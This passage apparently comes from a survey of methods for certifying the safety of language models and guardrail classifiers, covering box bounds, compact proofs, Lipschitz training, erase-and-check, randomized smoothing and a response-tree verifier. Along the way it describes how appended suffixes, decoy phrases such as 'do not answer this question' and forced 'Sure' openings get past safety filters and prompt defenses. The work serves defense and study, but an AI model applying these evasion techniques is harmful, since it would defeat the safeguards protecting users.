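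Kezins, Ekka and colleagues addressed part of this problem in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (May 2026). They studied guardrail classifiers, which are separate models that screen text for harmful content, and trained three from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier turns a text into a vector x, and a final step, the classification head, computes σ(w · x + b).

Kezins and colleagues verified only the head. Instead of a prompt set, they used regions of vectors fitted to 10,000 examples of toxic text, and asked whether every point in a region scores above the threshold. If the region is a box in which each coordinate xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the lowest score before the sigmoid is

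b + the sum over i of min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ).

This is interval propagation through a single affine step, and interval propagation is exact for such a step. With weights (2, −1), b = 0 and the box [1, 2] × [0, 3], the minimum is 2 − 3 = −1, at the point (1, 3). The sigmoid turns this into 0.27, which fails a threshold of 0.5, even though the center of the box scores 0.82. The calculation takes almost no time, no matter how large the model that produces x is.

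To fit the boxes more closely, Kezins and colleagues rotated the axes to match the spread of the examples. They also tried grouping similar examples and giving each group its own box. In every configuration, at least one box contained a failing point, for all three classifiers and at every threshold tested.

The single boxes had to fail because each contained all 10,000 examples, and the lowest scores among the examples were far below every threshold: 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama. Running the classifiers on the examples would have revealed the same failures and provided an actual text demonstrating each one.

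Such a box might fail even if the classifier made no mistakes on real text. Suppose x has 4,096 independent coordinates with the same normal distribution, and all the weights have the same size. Among 10,000 examples, each coordinate reaches about 3.9 standard deviations from its mean. At the worst corner of the box, all 4,096 coordinates are that far out at once, which puts the score about 250 standard deviations below its average. Real coordinates and weights are less uniform, but the corner can still be very far from any example.

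The probabilistic version replaces the box with a mixture of normal distributions fitted to the same vectors. If x is normal with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then w · x + b is normal with mean w · μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. The share of the fitted distribution that scores above the threshold is then easy to calculate. For example, if w · x + b has mean 1 and variance 1, and the threshold is 0.5 (0 before the sigmoid), the share is 84%.

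| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful test texts caught, of 100 | Harmless test texts flagged, of 100 | Share of fitted distribution above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 | 3 | 80% |
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100 | 59 | 100% |

The higher thresholds for GPT-2 and BERT balance the two kinds of error, and the lower ones equal the lowest score among the 100 harmful test texts. For Llama, both rules give a threshold of 0.80. Lowering BERT's threshold raises its share from 55% to 100% after rounding, but it then flags most harmless texts.

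The shares in the last column describe the fitted distribution, which may not match real harmful text. BERT's 55% is far below the 86 of 100 test texts that it caught. Kezins and colleagues chose the threshold using those same texts, which somewhat inflates the 86, but the gap looks too large to be explained by that and chance. The normal distribution may fit badly, or the test texts may be easier than the 10,000 examples. The figures also have no confidence level, so they aren't statistical certificates.

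A fitted region can also miss most new harmful text. Kezins and colleagues fitted a box to 9,900 of the Llama classifier's vectors and tested it on 100 new harmful examples. The box contained 23% of them, and several boxes together contained at most 28%. They conclude that Llama's vectors for harmful text are spread over a very wide region.

Much of the effect may come from the number of coordinates. The chance that a new example falls outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones in a given coordinate is 2 in 9,901. With 4,096 independent coordinates, a new example would fall inside every range only 44% of the time. The same calculation gives 86% for GPT-2 small's 768 coordinates, close to the 83% that Kezins and colleagues measured for their GPT-2 classifier. Even if the Llama box had passed, the proof would not have covered most new harmful texts of the same kind, let alone kinds of harm missing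 from the examples.

### Can any prompt reach a failing point?

The main objection to the box results is that a failing point may not correspond to any prompt, as with regions of embedding space. Mishra and colleagues call points that no prompt produces "holes". A point chosen by a formula, such as the worst corner of a box, is almost certainly a hole.

But an attacker doesn't need to reach that exact point. In the example with weights (2, −1), every point with 2x₁ less than x₂ scores below 0.5. These points form a triangle that covers one twelfth of the box, and any harmful prompt whose vector lies in it gets past the filter. There are about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of up to 100 tokens, so some may well have vectors in the triangle, but nobody knows how the vectors are distributed. Mishra and colleagues prove only that exact matches almost never occur for steered activations. They also searched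 for close matches in three models and found none, but close matches could still exist.

Kezins and colleagues say that turning a failing vector back into text is fundamentally impossible. This is true for a hole, because no text produces that vector. But in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in models such as GPT-2, different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. They found no two prompts with the same vector in billions of comparisons on six models. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding could create exceptions. Apart from those exceptions, a vector that a prompt produces identifies that prompt in principle.

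Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers the prompt one token at a time, trying vocabulary tokens at each position until one reproduces the known vector. For a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, this takes at most ten million trials. But the algorithm requires the vectors at every position, and a failing point supplies only one. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from only the last vector to future work.

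To turn a box result into a guarantee over a prompt set, a verifier would have to prove that every prompt in S produces a vector inside the box. That means bounding all the layers before the head, which this method avoids.

### A guarantee about averages

A different certificate tests whether a sparse autoencoder preserves the information the model uses to predict text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, ran the remaining layers as usual, and measured how well the altered model predicted ordinary web text. From this they derived an upper bound, with 95% confidence, on the original model's average loss (a measure of prediction error).

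At the 31st of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, the altered model's loss was 6.2 bits per token. The reconstruction changed the loss by 0.9 bits on average, and allowances for features missing from the calibration data and for sampling error added 0.8, making the limit 7.9 bits. Guessing uniformly among all tokens gives 17.0, so the reconstruction kept a useful amount of information. Using the original model directly gives a tighter limit of about 5.5 bits from the same data, but that wouldn't test the autoencoder.

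This guarantee covers whole reconstructions and average prediction error, so it doesn't show that any particular feature tracks harm. It also does little to rule out rare failures, because a reconstruction that failed completely on one text in 10,000 would change the average loss by at most 0.0017 bits. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used random tokens instead of normal text, the limit was no better than guessing, and some attacks consist of text that looks random.

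Their results for different layers are a further problem for bounding only the early part of a model. At four of the layers they tested among the first 17 in Llama-3-8B, no amount of data could have produced a limit better than guessing. When the reconstruction replaced the activations at the earliest of these layers, the model's most likely next token matched the original's only 0.8% of the time, compared with 67% for a layer near the end. This pattern may depend on the autoencoders. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept 64 features per token, although the Llama autoencoders normally use 192, and GPT-2 small showed much less difference between layers. But in Llama-3-8B, at least, these features preserve the least of what the model computes at the early layers, which would take the least computation to bound.

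## Can models be understood or built so that proofs become short?

General-purpose verifiers apply the same rules to every network, so they must allow for combinations of values that a particular model never produces. A proof can rule out some of these combinations if it uses knowledge of how that model works. Developers can also train or design a model so that simple proofs succeed.

### A proof based on an explanation

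Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which algorithm a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such an explanation to prove how often a small transformer is right. The model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP and no layer normalization, and its vectors have 32 coordinates. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and on average the copies answered 99.92% of inputs correctly.

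There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can test them all and compare each shorter proof with the exact answer.

The model learned a simple algorithm. The attention score rises by about 1.24 from each number to the next, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the one just below it. The head then copies what it attends to into the output. If the largest number is 50, it gets 99.4% of the attention when the other three are all 45, but 53% when they are all 49.

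One shortcut comes from attention being a weighted average. Multiplying the gap between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one by the softmax's denominator gives a sum with one term per position. If order is ignored, the sum for an input containing both a and b is the average of the sums for two simpler inputs, one with a in both places and one with b in both. So if the right answer has the higher logit in both simpler inputs, it also does in the mixed one. The proof therefore only has to test inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues proved a version that also allows for the worst order. Feng and Stiller's easy case, a single attention head, relies on the same additivity.

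A shorter proof also uses the learned attention pattern. Numbers far below the largest get little attention, so the proof can group them and use the worst case for what the head copies from any of them. If the model might fail for one member of the group, the whole group counts as wrong.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Inputs proved correct, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
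| Test inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the splitting trick described below | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Group small numbers and approximate two of the model's matrices | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with errors bounded by singular values alone | 4 million | 0.0003% |

The first shortcut cuts the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and weakens the bound by less than five percentage points. The computation needed to test every input grows exponentially with input length, while the shorter proof's computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size and the square of the input length. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and inputs 20 tokens long, the shorter proof takes roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ steps, whereas exhaustive testing would have to cover 10¹⁰⁰ inputs. The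 argument works only for one-layer models without MLPs.

Gross and colleagues state their results as bounds on average accuracy, which is weaker than a threshold claim over all inputs. But their proofs count the inputs on which the model is shown to be correct, so the 95.3% result also proves a threshold claim over those inputs. An attacker would pick from the remaining 790,000 or so, which the proof does not cover.

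### How small errors defeat the bound

The splitting trick bounds the sum of two quantities that depend on the same variable. Suppose f is 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1, while g is between 9 and 11 when y = 0 and between −1 and 1 when y = 1. Their sum is always at least 9. Minimizing them separately gives only 0 − 1 = −1, because each minimum uses a different y. The trick instead moves the average of g for each y into f, which makes f equal 10 in both cases and leaves a remainder of at least −1. The bound is then 10 − 1 = 9, which is exact. In the table, this trick doubles the share of inputs proved correct.

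The method works because the researchers knew which quantities varied together, and the bounds failed where they didn't. For example, the table of attention scores between numbers is a product of four matrices, and one simple pattern in it is about 620 times as strong as the next. To save work, the researchers tried replacing each matrix with its own main pattern and bounding what was left over. Each leftover was small, but they didn't know how the leftovers varied together, so they had to assume the worst possible combination. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proof useless.

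If 1,000 errors of size 0.01 have unrelated signs, their total is typically about 0.3, but a proof that can't show why they cancel has to allow for a total of 10. Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. They suspect that, in many cases, there is no short explanation people could understand for why such errors stay small.

### Later work on compact proofs

A failed proof can reveal that an explanation is wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two research teams' contradictory accounts of a model that had learned to combine elements of a mathematical group. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proposes a more complete explanation and tests it with compact proofs. The proofs gave useful bounds for a large fraction of the models. Many of the models for which the proofs failed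 turned out not to fit the explanation.

These proofs require people to write a new argument for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a network that describes activations at many layers using one shared list of features. The proof follows the features through the model and bounds the difference between the crosscoder's description and the real activations. If layer l can enlarge an existing error by a factor of at most K, and the description adds a new error e at that layer, then

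error after layer l ≤ K × (error after layer l − 1) + e.

With K = 2 and e = 0.1, the bound reaches 102 after ten layers. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the paper's bounds are useful within an MLP layer but not for the whole model.

Much of the new error comes from features that interact at the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied 30% of the total feature strength at a typical neuron. Penalizing interactions during training raised this share to 80%, but increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by 20%. The resulting description is easier to use in a proof, but no one has yet used it to bound a complete language model.

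### Proving that a model ignores part of its prompt

*Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) takes a different approach that covers a set of actual token strings. Each prompt consists of a fixed text s, any text t up to a stated length, and one fixed final token, such as a question mark. The paper calls a model "overwhelmed" by s if its next token, always chosen as the one with the highest logit, is the same for every t.

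The proof compares the worst-case deviation with the gap between the two highest logits on one allowed prompt. The worst-case deviation is an upper bound on how much any logit can differ between two allowed prompts, and the gap takes a single forward pass to measure. If the deviation is less than half the gap, the same token has the highest logit on every allowed prompt. For example, if the top two logits are 12 and 9 and no logit can change by more than 1.4, the first stays at or above 10.6 and the second at or below 10.4.

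The algorithm starts to bound the deviation by calculating the most attention the free text can receive. It finds the lowest possible score for each fixed token and the highest possible score at each free position, checking every token in the vocabulary. Suppose there are 500 fixed tokens with scores of at least 0 and 20 free tokens with scores of at most 1. After exponentiation, the fixed tokens contribute at least 500 and the free tokens at most 54, so the free text gets less than 10% of the attention. If the free tokens could score 5, their share could reach 86%. The algorithm multiplies the largest possible share by the largest value a free token can contribute, adds the effects of normalization, and carries the total through to the logits.

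This is a guarantee over discrete prompts because the maximum at each free position includes every token. It doesn't require choosing a radius or relying on an embedding region that might miss a prompt. The bound is still a relaxation because it takes the worst case at each position separately.

It also supports threshold claims. If a model is overwhelmed and its next token is harmless on one prompt in the set, its next token is harmless on every prompt in the set. Even when the model isn't overwhelmed, no logit can exceed its value on a tested prompt by more than the deviation.

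Stambler and colleagues tested a narrower version of the algorithm, in which the free text can be any reordering of one passage. They trained a single-layer model with 512-coordinate vectors on news articles. One passage was a line from *Hamlet* with more than 10²¹ distinct word orders, too many to test. When the fixed text repeated "what is it", the algorithm proved that the model's next token was the same for every order. The bound stayed flat for short fixed texts, then fell sharply when the fixed text reached around 180 tokens and again at around 350.

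Reordering is easier to handle partly because the paper defines normalization as averaging each coordinate over all positions. The free text can therefore affect the scaling of every other token, but reordering that text doesn't change the scaling. Standard layer normalization works within each token's vector, so a proof for a standard model would need a modified argument.

The guarantee covers one generated token. When the researchers added each new token to the fixed text and ran the algorithm again, some proofs kept succeeding, but others failed after a few tokens. They say extending the method to more layers is straightforward but gives bounds too loose to be useful.

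This approach also conflicts with usefulness, because a chatbot that ignores whatever the user types is easy to certify, but nobody would want it. An overwhelming text can even be an attack, because it might make a model ignore its safety instructions. A practical version would have to let the free text change the rest of the answer while proving that it can't change a measure of harm much.

### Training for the proof

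Certified training changes a model's weights to lower a proven upper bound on its worst-case error, which can make the model more robust and the bound tighter. The 2019 classifiers certified against word substitutions relied on this method, which lowered their accuracy by a few percentage points.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* applies certified training to a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer. It seeks a provable bound, δ, on how far any coordinate of the autoencoder's reconstruction can be from the real activation when synonyms or paraphrases replace parts of a sentence. Certified training lowered this bound by about 90% and left GPT-2 itself unchanged, so GPT-2 lost no ability.

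Verifiers could not carry the whole set of sentences through the earlier layers, so the researchers drew a convex hull around activations they had computed at the sixth layer. The proof may not cover a paraphrase they didn't run, because its activations could fall outside the hull. The proof also guarantees little about which features stay active, since only two or three of the original sentence's 20 strongest features provably remained among the strongest. Some of that instability probably comes from GPT-2, whose predicted next token changed in 21% of cases when one word was replaced with a synonym.

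### Limiting how sensitive a model can be

A function has a Lipschitz bound of K if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than Kd. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how this bound can certify a classifier's prediction with one forward pass. If the top score leads the next by m, moving the input by less than m/(K√2) cannot change the top class. With K = 1 and a lead of 3, that distance is about 2.1.

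The difficulty is keeping K small. The simplest way to bound K for a network is to multiply the bounds of its layers, but this can greatly overestimate it. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they change nothing, so K is 1, but each layer has a bound of 2, so the product is 4. After ten such pairs, the product is about a million.

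Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz bound over all inputs, because its sensitivity grows with the size of the vectors it multiplies. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified attention and the residual connections, removed layer normalization, and limited throughout training how far each weight matrix could stretch a vector. A 2-million-parameter model trained this way on Shakespeare had a Lipschitz bound below 2 and predicted 60% of tokens correctly.

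Bounding the model reduced accuracy much more on internet text. A 145-million-parameter model with a bound below 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model's accuracy, Newhouse and colleagues had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to rule out anything of interest. Yet on one batch of text, the largest activation in that model was only 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. The training evidently reduced the activations, but multiplying the layers' bounds could not prove by how much.

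A Lipschitz bound covers every prompt, but it is informative only near a prompt whose output is already known. If swapping one token moves the input by a distance of 1, a Lipschitz constant of 10 allows the output to move by up to 10. The study didn't prove any threshold claim over prompts.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy reflects a basic mismatch, because attention often has to switch sharply from one token to another and a strict limit on sensitivity prevents this. The drop from 39.4% to 21.2% fits that argument, though better training or tighter ways of computing the bound might reduce it. Size alone isn't the obstacle, since *LipNeXt* (2026) describes Lipschitz-bounded image classifiers with up to a billion parameters whose results kept improving with size. Their certificates cover small changes to pixels, whereas replacing a word can move a prompt a long way in embedding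 space.

Lipschitz bounds can also certify repairs to a trained model. *WARP* (2026) adjusts an inner layer of a text classifier until it labels every example on a finite list correctly, by a margin of at least γ. If the remaining layers have a Lipschitz bound of L, any vector within γ/(2L) of an example's internal vector gets the same label. This guarantees the labels of the listed texts, but doesn't identify which other texts fall within the radius.

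Measuring distance in edits avoids this problem. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes how Abad Rocamora and colleagues divided each layer's output by its Lipschitz constant, which limits how much inserting, deleting or replacing one character can change the classifier's scores. If each edit can reduce the winning label's lead by at most 1, a label with a lead of 2.3 still wins after any two edits. The proof covers every string within that edit distance and takes one forward pass, making it about 10,000 times faster than earlier methods. However, the method requires a shallow convolutional classifier, and its certified rate still falls quickly as the number of edits grows.

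### Replacing the model with an automaton

A weighted automaton is a much simpler sequence model than a transformer. It keeps a short vector of numbers, multiplies it by the fixed matrix for each token it reads, and turns the final vector into an output. Computer scientists already have algorithms for comparing and simplifying automata. Agarwal and colleagues show how to approximate a one-layer transformer with a weighted automaton.

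The paper first rewrites attention as a running average. Suppose the first two tokens have exponentiated scores of 1 and 3 and values of 10 and 2. The average starts at 10, and the second token changes it to (1 × 10 + 3 × 2)/4 = 4. A recurrent network can compute this by storing only the current average and the total of the exponentiated scores. (The paper's formula mistakenly divides by the total again at the end, but this is easy to correct.) The scores depend on the final token's query, so the network has to know that token from the start or keep separate totals for each possible final token.

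The second step builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, both up to length θ. Each entry is the model's output on the combined text. If the table's structure is simple enough, an automaton with r states reproduces the model exactly on every text of up to θ tokens. Otherwise, the paper bounds the error on those texts.

The problem is building the table, which requires running the model on texts of up to 2θ tokens, while the guarantee covers only texts of up to θ tokens. Testing the covered prompts directly would take less computation and give exact answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the table needs about 10²⁰ entries even when θ = 2. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the computation grows exponentially and have not implemented the method on real transformers.

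Even with the automaton, we might not be able to bound the output over every prompt, because no algorithm can decide for every weighted automaton whether some text, however long, pushes its output above a threshold. The paper also offers a test of whether a model's outputs match a known automaton, but the test uses random samples, so it gives only a statistical guarantee.

### Transformers that become readable programs

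Another option is to restrict a transformer so tightly that software can convert it into ordinary code. In a Transformer Program, attention can only select positions and copy or add their values, and each MLP is a lookup table. Training starts with mixtures of the allowed options and gradually narrows each mixture to a single option.

In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) tested such models on nine small tasks. They used Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, to search for errors, and confirmed each one by running the extracted Python code. One task was to output how often each number in a list occurs. One program got every sampled test right, but Z3 found that it output six for a list of seven 4s. The code counted the seven 4s correctly but couldn't output seven, because its training data had never required that answer.

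Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained the model from five starting points. All five models were then correct on all 335,922 lists of one to seven numbers drawn from six symbols. This proves that they are correct on the entire set, but the proof required running every list. A separate model trained on the original data had failed on 42 of the lists, so a random sample of 2,000 lists would miss every failure about 78% of the time.

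Even at this size, the solver took around 100 minutes to check inputs of seven tokens, including a start marker, on a related counting task. At eight tokens it hadn't finished after eight hours, so the researchers ran every input instead. A solver can explain a failure or prove a claim without listing every case, but here its running time grew too quickly to extend the guarantee to inputs too long to enumerate.

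The restrictions also make models less capable. An addition model got 90.5% of complete answers right while it could still mix choices, but the program extracted from it got only 14.2%. After further changes to training, the best addition model reached 76.3%. Readable code can still be hard to understand. The programs that rank numbers by frequency have more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues could explain individual errors in them but not the full algorithm.

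### Could AI write the missing arguments?

AI systems now write machine-checked proofs about mathematics and ordinary software, so they might also write proofs about particular networks, though this is still conjecture. In the compact proofs published so far, people devised the arguments and computers did the calculations. The crosscoder method would automate part of this work, but its bounds are still useless for whole models.

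Compact proofs have a structure that suits automation. Each consists of a general theorem that a certain calculation never overstates any model's accuracy, and the calculation itself for one set of weights. If the theorem is correct, a wrong explanation of the model can weaken the bound but can't make it false. An AI system could therefore try thousands of explanations and keep whichever gave the best bound. People wouldn't need to trust the AI if a proof checker verified the theorem and the calculation.

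The strongest argument for this approach is that AI might find reasons why errors cancel that are too long or strange for people to work out. Gross and colleagues doubt that short, understandable reasons often exist, but software can check a proof that no person understands, and a million-line proof could still be far shorter than one that tests every prompt. Yet some true claims may have no manageable proof at all, as Feng and Stiller's complexity results suggest. A better proof writer also can't certify a model that violates the bound on some prompt in the set, so developers would have to fix the model first.

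Gross and colleagues suggest another approach, estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case. This estimate could be much closer to the model's usual behavior, but an attacker would look for the unusual prompts on which the errors add up.

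## What can be guaranteed without analyzing the weights?

Methods that only query a model can handle much larger models than bound propagation can, because running a 70-billion-parameter model instead of GPT-2 takes more hardware but no new theory. But Agarwal and colleagues pointed out that a verifier that can only run a model has to test every prompt in a set before it can certify the set. The methods below avoid testing every prompt by wrapping the model in software that is easier to reason about, by covering one prompt at a time, or by giving a statistical answer.

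### Defenses that come with no guarantee

Developers often protect a model by adding safety instructions to its prompt or filtering suspicious text. In *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) attacked four such defenses, three that add safety prompts and one that rejects improbable text, on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attacker knew the weights and the defense, and could append 20 tokens to each harmful request. The attack succeeded on every request for every pairing of defense and model except one, where it succeeded on 98%.

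The same defenses had looked strong against attackers who knew the model but not the defense. On Llama-3-8B, one of the added prompts stopped all six attacks that Chen and colleagues tried, on all 50 requests.

Defenses that randomly alter the prompt did better against the fully informed attacker, who failed on 62% to 88% of requests. But randomness also disrupts the attacker's search, so these figures probably overstate how safe the defenses are. Chen and colleagues point out that 20 tokens is enough to append "do not answer this question", which can make a safety detector label a harmful request as safe.

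### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proposed an early method with a guarantee in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023). It uses a separate filter to label text as harmful or harmless. To protect against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the method runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It blocks the prompt if the filter labels any of these 21 versions as harmful.

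If an attacker appends up to 20 tokens to a harmful request, one of the 21 versions the filter checks is the original request. So if the filter catches the original, the system blocks it with any suffix of up to 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this covers about 10¹⁰⁰ prompts, and the proof takes one run of the filter on the original request. The guarantee holds with certainty for a filter of any size.

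The number of versions the software has to check rises quickly when the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. For a 100-token prompt, it is 166,751 with up to three inserted tokens and about 79 million with up to five. Checking more versions also makes the software more likely to block a harmless prompt. For example, "How do I build a bomb shelter" becomes a harmful request when the software erases the last word. The guarantee doesn't apply if an attacker rewords a harmful request so that the filter misses it.

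### Randomized smoothing

Erase-and-check handles added tokens, and randomized smoothing can also handle replaced ones. It makes many noisy copies of a prompt, for example by masking each token with probability β. A detector checks each copy, and the smoothed score is the share it labels harmful. The system blocks the prompt if this score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose β is 0.25, the detector flags 95% of the noisy copies of a harmful request, and an attacker changes one token of the request. The original token is visible in 75% of the original request's copies, so the changed prompt can't produce those. A mask hides the token in the other 25%, and both prompts produce these copies equally often. In the worst case, the detector flags every copy where the original token is visible, which accounts for 75 of the 95 percentage points. The other 20 points must come from copies that both prompts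 produce, so the detector flags at least 20% of the changed prompt's copies.

Chen and colleagues show that this is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of fixed capacity with the best possible items. Each possible noisy copy is an item. Its weight is the probability that the original prompt produces it, and its cost is the probability that the changed prompt does. The worst-case detector has to select items with a total weight of 95% at the lowest total cost, so it takes those with the lowest cost per unit of weight first. Here, the first 75 points of weight cost nothing, and the remaining 20 cost one point each. If the attacker changes d tokens, the result is

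new score ≥ old score − (1 − βᵈ).

| Tokens changed | Chance that the noise masks all of them | Guaranteed share of copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 20% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 1.56% | None |

The same calculation works for other kinds of noise, such as replacing tokens with random ones. If the old score is the only known fact about the detector, no method can prove a higher bound.

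The guarantee covers every way of changing d tokens, but it is statistical, because the score before the change is estimated from a sample of noisy copies. Chen and colleagues used a million copies per request and allowed a 1% chance of error. The attacker's choice of prompt doesn't affect the confidence level, because only the noise is random.

### How many changed tokens can smoothing cover?

Chen and colleagues turned ordinary chat models into detectors by asking them whether a request was unsafe. They made noisy copies of each request by randomly replacing tokens, and a second model repaired each copy before the detector judged it. With a 10% chance of replacing each token, they certified a GPT-4o detector against an average of 2.02 changed tokens on a standard collection of harmful requests. With a 25% chance, they report an average certified suffix of 6.41 tokens. Their abstract attributes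 the suffix figure to GPT-4o, but their detailed results list it under Llama-3-8B.

Two tokens may be close to the limit for such short requests. Changing one token turns "how to make a bomb" into "how to make a cake", which a detector should not flag. Chen and colleagues estimate that the limit, based on human judgment, averages 2.12 token changes. The method falls further short of this limit on longer prompts. When they repeated each request five times, the estimated limit rose to 14.6 tokens, but the best certified average for Llama-3-8B was 6.84.

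These certificates are also weaker in practice than they sound. With masking at noise rate β, the guaranteed score after d changes cannot exceed βᵈ, even if the detector is perfect on the original. That limit is 1% for two changed tokens and 10% noise, and 1 in 4,096 for a six-token suffix and 25% noise. Random replacement gives almost the same limits when the vocabulary is large. To guarantee blocking the suffix attack, the system has to react when only one noisy copy in thousands looks harmful, and it would need about 19,000 copies of a prompt to have a 99% chance of seeing one. A system that checked only one noisy copy would have a guaranteed detection rate of about 0.02%. The detector would also have to make almost no mistakes on noisy copies of harmless prompts, or the system would block those prompts too.

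Adding more noise extends the guarantee to longer suffixes. With 50% noise, the average certified suffix length for Llama-3-8B rose to 11.47 tokens. If the noise replaces every token of the suffix, the guarantee covers suffixes of any length, because the suffix can't affect the detector. However, the system then can't distinguish a harmless request about a bomb shelter from a harmful one about a bomb.

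### Why the guarantee covers a detector and not the answers

The limit of βᵈ also explains why smoothing hasn't produced useful guarantees about what a model writes. A detector can work with a very low threshold because a system can block a prompt when only 1% of its copies look harmful. For answers, the score would be the probability that the model responds harmlessly, which people would want to be close to 100%. With two changed tokens and 10% masking, the highest probability that smoothing can guarantee is 1%.

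Chen and colleagues define a guarantee of this kind but acknowledge that they may need more information about the network to get a practical bound from it. They also consider proving that a reply won't begin with "Sure", an opening many attacks try to force, but an attacker could aim for a different one.

Smoothing and erase-and-check therefore guarantee that a system blocks certain prompts. If a harmful prompt gets past the detector, neither method limits the model's response.

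### Bounding every answer to one prompt

Wadhwa and colleagues' verifier, BEAVER, bounds the probability that a model's response to a single prompt is harmful. It needs the model's next-token probabilities, so developers can use it on their own models and anyone can use it on open-weight ones, but it doesn't work through an interface that returns only text.

The November 2026 version stores partial responses in a tree called a token trie. The root is the empty response, and each branch adds one token with its probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance that the model starts its response that way. The tips of the tree, or leaves, form the frontier. Each leaf is a complete harmless response, a complete harmful response, or unresolved. At any time,

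total of harmful leaves ≤ probability of harm ≤ total of harmful and unresolved leaves.

The program applies branch-and-bound to responses instead of prompts. At each step, it selects the unresolved leaf with the highest probability. If that leaf is a complete response, the oracle (the rule that defines harm) labels it. Otherwise, one forward pass gives the probability of every possible next token, and each token adds a new leaf.

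For example, suppose a model always answers with one word. The word is "No" with probability 0.6, "Sure" with probability 0.3 and "Perhaps" with probability 0.1, and the oracle counts only "Sure" as harmful.

| Leaves resolved | Harm is at least | Harm is at most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| "No" | 0 | 0.4 |
| "No" and "Sure" | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| All three | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Starting with "Perhaps" would have lowered the upper bound only to 0.9. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that expanding the most likely leaf first is the best strategy for resolving every partial or complete response with a probability above some tolerance ε. Any verifier of this type has to expand all the partial responses above ε, and this strategy expands only those. It never has to pass through an unlikely leaf to reach a likely one, because adding tokens can't make a response more probable.

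The number of expansions is also limited. The probabilities of all partial responses of a given length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/ε of them can exceed ε. With ε = 0.001 and responses of up to 32 tokens, there are fewer than 32,000 expansions, compared with 10¹⁶⁰ possible responses for a vocabulary of 100,000. To save memory, the program drops very unlikely tokens, but it counts their probability as unresolved, so the bounds stay valid.

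Some oracles can judge a response before it ends. In an example from Wadhwa and colleagues, a model writes shell commands, and any command containing "rm", which deletes files, counts as a violation. Judging only complete responses took eight forward passes and proved that the violation probability was at least 9%. Stopping as soon as a forbidden command appeared took five passes and proved that it was at least 17%.

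### Results on models with up to 70 billion parameters

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on toxic text, insecure code and leaked email addresses. For each task, they used 300 prompts, each placing one of 32 or 50 requests inside a system prompt designed to encourage the bad behavior. They called a prompt risky if the probability of a violation was above 10%, and safe otherwise. The table shows how many prompts they could certify as risky or safe.

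| Model | Toxic text: risky | Safe | Undecided | Insecure code: risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 | 103 | 54 | 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 | 117 | 59 | 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 | 120 | 19 | 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 74 | 133 | 97 | 57 | 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 | 155 | 25 | 120 |

BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on the toxicity and code tasks. The researchers compared it with a verifier they built that samples complete responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. BEAVER certified prompts as risky 7.6 times as often as this verifier for toxic text and 1.2 times as often for code. For email addresses, the two methods certified almost the same number of prompts, but sampling took 13 times as many forward passes.

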